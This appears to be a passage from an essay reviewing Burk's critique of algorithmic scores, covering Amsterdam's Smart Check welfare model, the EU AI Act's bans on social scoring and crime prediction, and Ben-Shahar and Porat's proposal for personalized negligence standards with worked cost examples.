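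Burk argues against Chander that machine bias is worse than human bias, because people defer to numbers that look objective and because a widely used system helps create the patterns it predicts. Both are reasons to check results more carefully, which is roughly what Chander recommends, and Burk's own proposal depends on such checks. He suggests using AI to diagnose bias rather than to make decisions, an idea he borrows from the media scholar Wendy Chun. For example, a patent office might use software to search its past decisions for signs of racial bias, but not to judge new applications. Chun compares this to weather forecasting, where people don't confuse the model with the weather itself.

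Amsterdam tested the reformers' methods unusually thoroughly, as Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2025. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided likely substitutes such as postal codes. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants who weren't Dutch more often than those who were. The designers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference in tests. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, it was biased against Dutch citizens and women. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and the city abandoned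 the project.

Amsterdam's experience counts against the idea that careful designers only need to clean the data once. It doesn't fit Burk's explanation very well either. If the model had just reproduced old prejudice, it should have kept flagging foreigners. A more ordinary explanation is that a few thousand past cases were a poor guide to new applicants. The city discovered the problem because it measured results, as Chander recommends, and it then sensibly stopped. But it never produced a score that was both accurate and fair, so its experience can't show whether such a score would still do harm.

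### Should a claimant know how to improve the score?

Burk asks what an agency should tell a parent about an abuse-risk score. If it explains the criteria, she might hide what is happening at home to stay below the threshold, or she might use the explanation to become a safer parent. He asks the same question about welfare claimants. He doesn't answer it in either case, but he presents both as further examples of the choice between fixed and improvable traits.

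The answer seems to depend more on what goes into the score. The Colorado score used past child protection records, which parents cannot improve by changing their behavior, although they could point out that a record was false or belonged to someone else. A claimant who learned that Amsterdam's welfare office counted earlier applications against her might avoid asking for help she was entitled to.

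An agency could show people their records and the reasons for a decision without coaching them to improve their scores. A social worker can tell a parent that a toddler needs a safer place to sleep, and that advice is useful whether or not following it would change a score. A family that the agency never investigates may not know that anyone reported it, and sending that family its risk score could cause the strain that Burk worries about.

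### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts some uses of scores but not others, as Burk recommends, though for different reasons. It bans two uses that are directly relevant to his examples. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and since August 2025 violators have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

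The first ban concerns social scoring by companies or governments, in which AI systems evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behavior or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or a household's internet connection. An agency that used only relevant financial records would normally be acting legally.

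The second ban covers AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, and police may still use software to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Tools that also use other evidence to assess a person's risk of reoffending generally count as high-risk under the Act, as do tools that assess eligibility for public benefits. The Act requires measures such as testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk tools.

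The legislators justified the ban on social scoring on grounds of dignity, equality and the danger of excluding whole groups. For crime prediction they relied on the presumption of innocence, writing that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". None of these reasons depends on scores changing the people they describe. The rule about unrelated settings comes closest to Burk, who objects to employers and even prospective dates consulting credit scores. But the Act differs from Burk on policing. Its ban on crime prediction protects individuals from predictions about themselves, and under the Commission's guidelines, forecasts about places generally fall outside it. A European city may therefore still use an algorithm to decide where to send its patrols, a use that Burk contrasts with placing stop lights.

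## A negligence score for each person

Courts measure negligence against a "reasonable person" partly because they once saw no workable alternative. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man who had caused a fire asked the court to judge him by his own limited intelligence. The judges refused because such a standard would vary as much as the length of people's feet. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, defended the common standard in 1881 by citing the impossibility of "nicely measuring a man's powers and limitations". Ben-Shahar and Porat argue in *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016) that data could now let courts do much of that measuring.

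They would replace the reasonable person with what they call the "reasonable you". Suppose a 65-year-old driving at 35 miles per hour hits a child who has run into the street. Today a court would ask whether that speed was safe for an average driver. Under a personal standard, it would consider this driver's eyesight, reactions and record, and perhaps what his behavior elsewhere suggests about how careful he is. Courts already do a little of this when they expect more of doctors than of laypeople and less of children than of adults.

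The case for going further is mostly economic. In one of Ben-Shahar and Porat's examples, an accident does $100 of harm, and a risky driver is three times as likely as a safe one to cause it at any level of care. The total cost is what the driver spends on care plus the expected harm.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Safe driver: accident risk | Safe driver: total cost | Risky driver: accident risk | Risky driver: total cost |
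|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $6 | 11% | $17 | 33% | $39 |
| Medium | $16 | 5% | $21 | 15% | $31 |
| High | $26 | 1% | $27 | 3% | $29 |

If half of drivers are safe and half are risky, the best uniform standard is medium care, at an average cost of $26. If the law instead requires only low care from safe drivers and high care from risky ones, the average cost falls to $23.

Ben-Shahar and Porat treat skill separately from risk. An inexperienced doctor, for example, may need far longer than a colleague to make a diagnosis. Ben-Shahar and Porat would require less of her on precautions she finds difficult and more on other precautions to compensate.

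### What the label "careless" would do

Economists often describe negligence using a test from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the harm (L), or B < PL.

Suppose an accident would do $10,000 of harm and a warning device would prevent it completely. An ordinary driver has a 1% chance of causing the accident, so the expected harm is $100 and she doesn't have to buy a device that costs $150. A driver whom the system scores as careless has a 3% chance, so the expected harm is $300. He has to buy the device if it costs $150 or $200, but not if it costs $400.

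The label raised his duty by obliging him to buy a gadget, but the same trait can also excuse him from paying attention. Suppose the precaution is steady concentration, which takes $80 worth of effort for an ordinary driver and $400 worth for him, because his mind wanders. She has a duty to concentrate, since $80 is less than $100, but he doesn't, since $400 is more than $300.

### Equality or individuality

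Burk thinks the choice between raising the duty and excusing the person is about values. A court serves equality if it holds a careless person to a stricter standard to bring him closer to the safety everyone expects, and individuality if it asks only for the care he can manage. Burk considers both approaches consistent with existing doctrine, and he accuses the advocates of personalized negligence of hiding the choice "in the rhetoric of costs and benefits".

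That is a little unfair to Ben-Shahar and Porat, who do give an answer. They would raise the duty for risky people and lower it for unskilled ones. If someone is both risky and unskilled and only one precaution is available, the stronger effect determines whether the duty rises or falls. A legislature that disliked excusing careless drivers could adopt another version they offer, in which a person's standard could rise above the ordinary one but never fall below it. But the calculations work only after someone has decided to minimize total cost, and Burk is right that this decision can't come from a score.

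Defenders reply that lawmakers would set the goal and use the data to pursue it. Ben-Shahar, in *What Is Personalized Law?*, a post about the 2021 book *Personalized Law* that he wrote with Porat, says the approach "could advance any goal of any law". Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, doubts this. He thinks the most natural justification for personalized law is utilitarian, and because he considers utilitarianism highly problematic, he would give personalized law only a limited role. Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, makes the more practical objection that lawmakers would have to set and weight their goals before handing the work to statisticians, but people often revise their goals when they see what achieving them involves. In the Hand example, a legislature might vote to minimize the total cost of accidents, then reconsider when it learned that this excused distractible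 drivers from concentrating.

Ben-Shahar argues that treating people identically is unjust when it ignores relevant differences between them. The University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022) gives the example of Finland, which bases traffic fines on the offender's daily disposable income. This personalized rule is already in force and seems fair enough, since a flat fine hurts a poor driver more. But it adjusts the penalty rather than the duty, and it doesn't predict anyone's behavior, so we can't learn much from it about negligence scores.

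Ben-Shahar also says that each person would be a "pool of one", judged on many factors rather than lumped into a group by race, sex or age. This is misleading. Geddes (2022) points out in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns across a population. A 3% score means roughly that three in a hundred drivers with similar records would cause the accident. The driver still belongs to a group, but software has put it together and he probably can't identify its other members. Ben-Shahar accepts that the system must not classify people as more dangerous merely because of discriminatory policies toward them. That will be difficult, because he prefers factors such as income, employment and past behavior, which discrimination can affect.

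The table shows another fairness problem. Under personalized standards, the risky driver spends $26 on care and the safe driver $6, yet the risky driver then causes accidents less often (3% against 11%). This is efficient, but it leaves both burdens and risks unequal. Ben-Shahar and Porat concede that distributive justice would not support the unequal burdens if people's riskiness comes from natural traits they can't control.

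### From a number to a verdict

Burk takes his explanation of how measurement turns into judgment from the sociologist Marion Fourcade, who distinguishes three kinds of ranking. A cardinal ranking assigns amounts, an ordinal ranking puts people in order, and a nominal ranking sorts them by what they are. In Burk's classroom example, the top student's points are cardinal, her first place is ordinal, and the label "smartest" is nominal. She gets that label even if some of her points came from class participation, and the student with the fewest points is labeled the dullest or the laziest.

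People could reinterpret a negligence score in the same way, reading a 3% risk first as "riskier than most drivers" and then as "a careless person". Burk thinks economic reasoning makes this more likely. Economists tend to treat what people spend on safety as a preference, and if they also assume that everyone is well informed, an accident starts to look like something the person chose and deserves.

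It is hard to say how far this would happen. Insurers have long based drivers' premiums on predicted risk, and a high premium seems to carry little stigma, though Burk could answer that insurers, unlike courts, don't pass judgment. The present standard also blames people for things they can't help. The defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* may have done his best, and a standard fitted to his abilities might have spared him the blame. But Burk cites the philosopher Herbert Morris for the idea that holding someone responsible is a backhanded form of respect, which the law withholds from small children. A court that excuses a driver because of his score saves him from paying, but it also treats him like a small child by withholding that respect.

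Burk expects the score to spread as credit scores did. Insurers might raise a low scorer's premiums or refuse to cover her, licensing officials might examine her more strictly, and police might watch her more closely. Opposing lawyers would demand her score before trial and offer it as evidence that she tends to be negligent. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. Burk imagines a new version, "the score speaks for itself", in which a court might presume negligence if the person's score were bad enough.

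Burk doesn't discuss an obstacle in American evidence law. Federal courts generally don't allow evidence of a person's character to prove that she acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion, and state courts have similar rules. But this may protect a driver less than it seems to, because in a personalized negligence case the court would need her score to set the standard of care. Jurors who had learned that she was three times as risky as other people would have to ignore that when deciding how she drove that day, and I doubt many of them would manage it.

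### Does hardship make people careless?

Burk also predicts that negligence scores would be self-fulfilling. He argues that poverty narrows people's attention and leads them to act imprudently, so poorer people would get worse scores. Their premiums would then rise, which would deepen their money troubles and make them more careless. For the link between poverty and carelessness, he relies mainly on research by Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and their colleagues, which has had mixed results in later tests.

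In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir gave some players of simple games far fewer turns or resources than others. The poorer players borrowed too much from later rounds, and in one experiment they did worse on an attention task afterward. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the attention experiment for a large replication project in 2018 and did not find the effect. When the original researchers reran their own experiments, they found the overborrowing again but not the effect on attention.

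In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on mental tests before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. In 2016, Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to be tested before or after payday and found no difference in cognitive performance, though the few days before payday are a milder hardship than the months before a harvest.

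The best evidence for Burk's argument appeared after his article. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2025), Supreet Kaur and colleagues paid some low-income manufacturing workers in India earlier than others. Those paid earlier produced about 7% more and made fewer unintentional mistakes, so money worries probably make some people less careful. But none of these studies measured accidents, and it's unclear whether a higher insurance premium would cause enough strain to have this effect.

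Personalized negligence would also have the opposite effect, because a high-risk score is supposed to make the driver take more care. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's table, a risky driver who moves from medium to high care cuts his accident risk from 15% to 3%. If he complies, the score makes its own prediction wrong. If an engineer then retrained the system on accident records without accounting for how much care each driver had taken, risky drivers would look like safe ones, the system would require less care of them, and accidents would rise again.

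### Gaming without the sociology

People can react to a score without internalizing it. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, reach much the same conclusion from ordinary self-interest. They imagine a health system that always treats the sickest patients first, so Bob, who has a bad liver, drinks a bottle of champagne to make it worse and moves up the transplant queue. If Uber charged less to customers who seemed sensitive to price, people could check fares on their usual routes and decline to book so that they seemed price-sensitive. A personalized rule works as intended only if nobody gains by changing their behavior in response, a condition economists call incentive compatibility. Barry and colleagues think personalized law will rarely meet this condition, and like Burk they warn that transparency can make manipulation easier.

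This strengthens Burk's claim about reactivity, which no longer depends on whether drivers respond to scores the way law schools respond to rankings. It also helps predict how people's behavior would change. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's example about skill, an unskilled person has to spend $9 on care and a skilled person $13. Becoming skilled would save society $16 but leave the person $4 worse off, even if the training were free. Ben-Shahar and Porat admit that personalizing by skill "destroys the incentives to invest in improved skills".

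Personalizing by risk does the reverse. A risky driver who becomes a safe one cuts his spending on care from $26 to $6, so he would pay up to $20 for an improvement worth only $12 to society. He would gain nothing from it under a uniform standard, so personalization at least gives him a reason to improve. Burk imagines "prudent care coaches" who help people raise their scores, and he worries that clients would spend money on their scores that they should have spent on safety. On these numbers, many people would pay such coaches to help them look less risky, and others might pay to learn how to look clumsy.

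In their 2016 article, Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest that courts could hold people to the skill they should have acquired, though they acknowledge that a court would need a lot of information to determine that level for each person. In *Manipulation*, a chapter of their 2021 book, they examine both the weakened incentive to gain skills and "pretending", in which people try to qualify for better treatment without changing their underlying traits. Ben-Shahar told the University of Chicago Law School that an algorithm with many data points would be harder to game, and Porat said that any rollout should be gradual and start where the data are most reliable.

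More data should make pretending harder, but a driver can still skip an advanced driving course because passing it would raise her duty of care. She isn't faking anything, and the system has measured her skill correctly.

Barry and colleagues conclude that personalized law may still be a valuable tool, even if it disappoints its enthusiasts. Burk is much more pessimistic, largely because he expects scores to carry a moral verdict. We can't predict that verdict from incentives alone, so this part of his case still depends on the sociology.

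### Standards that change with the model

A standard of care can guide only people who can anticipate it. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that a personal standard should often be easier to anticipate than a uniform one, because people know more about themselves than about the average person. But a driver who knows her own abilities still has to guess how the model will score them.

Gillis (2024), in *Unstable Personalized Law*, a response to the 2021 book, shows why that may be difficult. Small changes to a credit model's training data could give the same borrower a different risk score, even though the model's overall accuracy stayed stable. If negligence scores were equally unstable, a driver's duty could change when nothing about her had. In the Hand example, she would have to buy a $200 device if a model put her risk at 2.4%, but not if an equally accurate update put it at 1.6%. The model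 might be updated several times before a trial, and the court would have to decide which version applied.

Ben-Shahar and Porat's simpler scheme might help. It would use a few steps instead of a continuous scale, such as speed limits of 15, 20 and 25 miles per hour for different drivers on the same road. Most small changes in a score would then leave a driver's limit the same, but a small change could still move a driver near a boundary up or down a whole step.

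Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, object to personalized rules more fundamentally. They think the rule of law requires a state to treat people as able to run their own lives, and to act through officials who can give reasons for what they do. General rules help with both. They argue that if a government instead sent each person commands that a machine had derived from patterns in data, it would be managing people rather than ruling by law. They would allow personalization only where it is compatible with these principles.

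This objection is strongest against rules such as a personal speed limit sent to a phone. It is weaker against a negligence score, because negligence law is already vague about what it requires and courts apply it to one person at a time, after the event. A judge could treat a score as one piece of evidence and still explain the decision.

Even so, *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), another comment on the book, argues that uniform rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. Two drivers under the same rule can compare how courts treated them. If each driver has a separate standard, neither can tell whether a difference in treatment is justified or prejudiced without knowing how the system set the standards. That is a good reason to disclose how the scores work, even if disclosure also encourages coaching.
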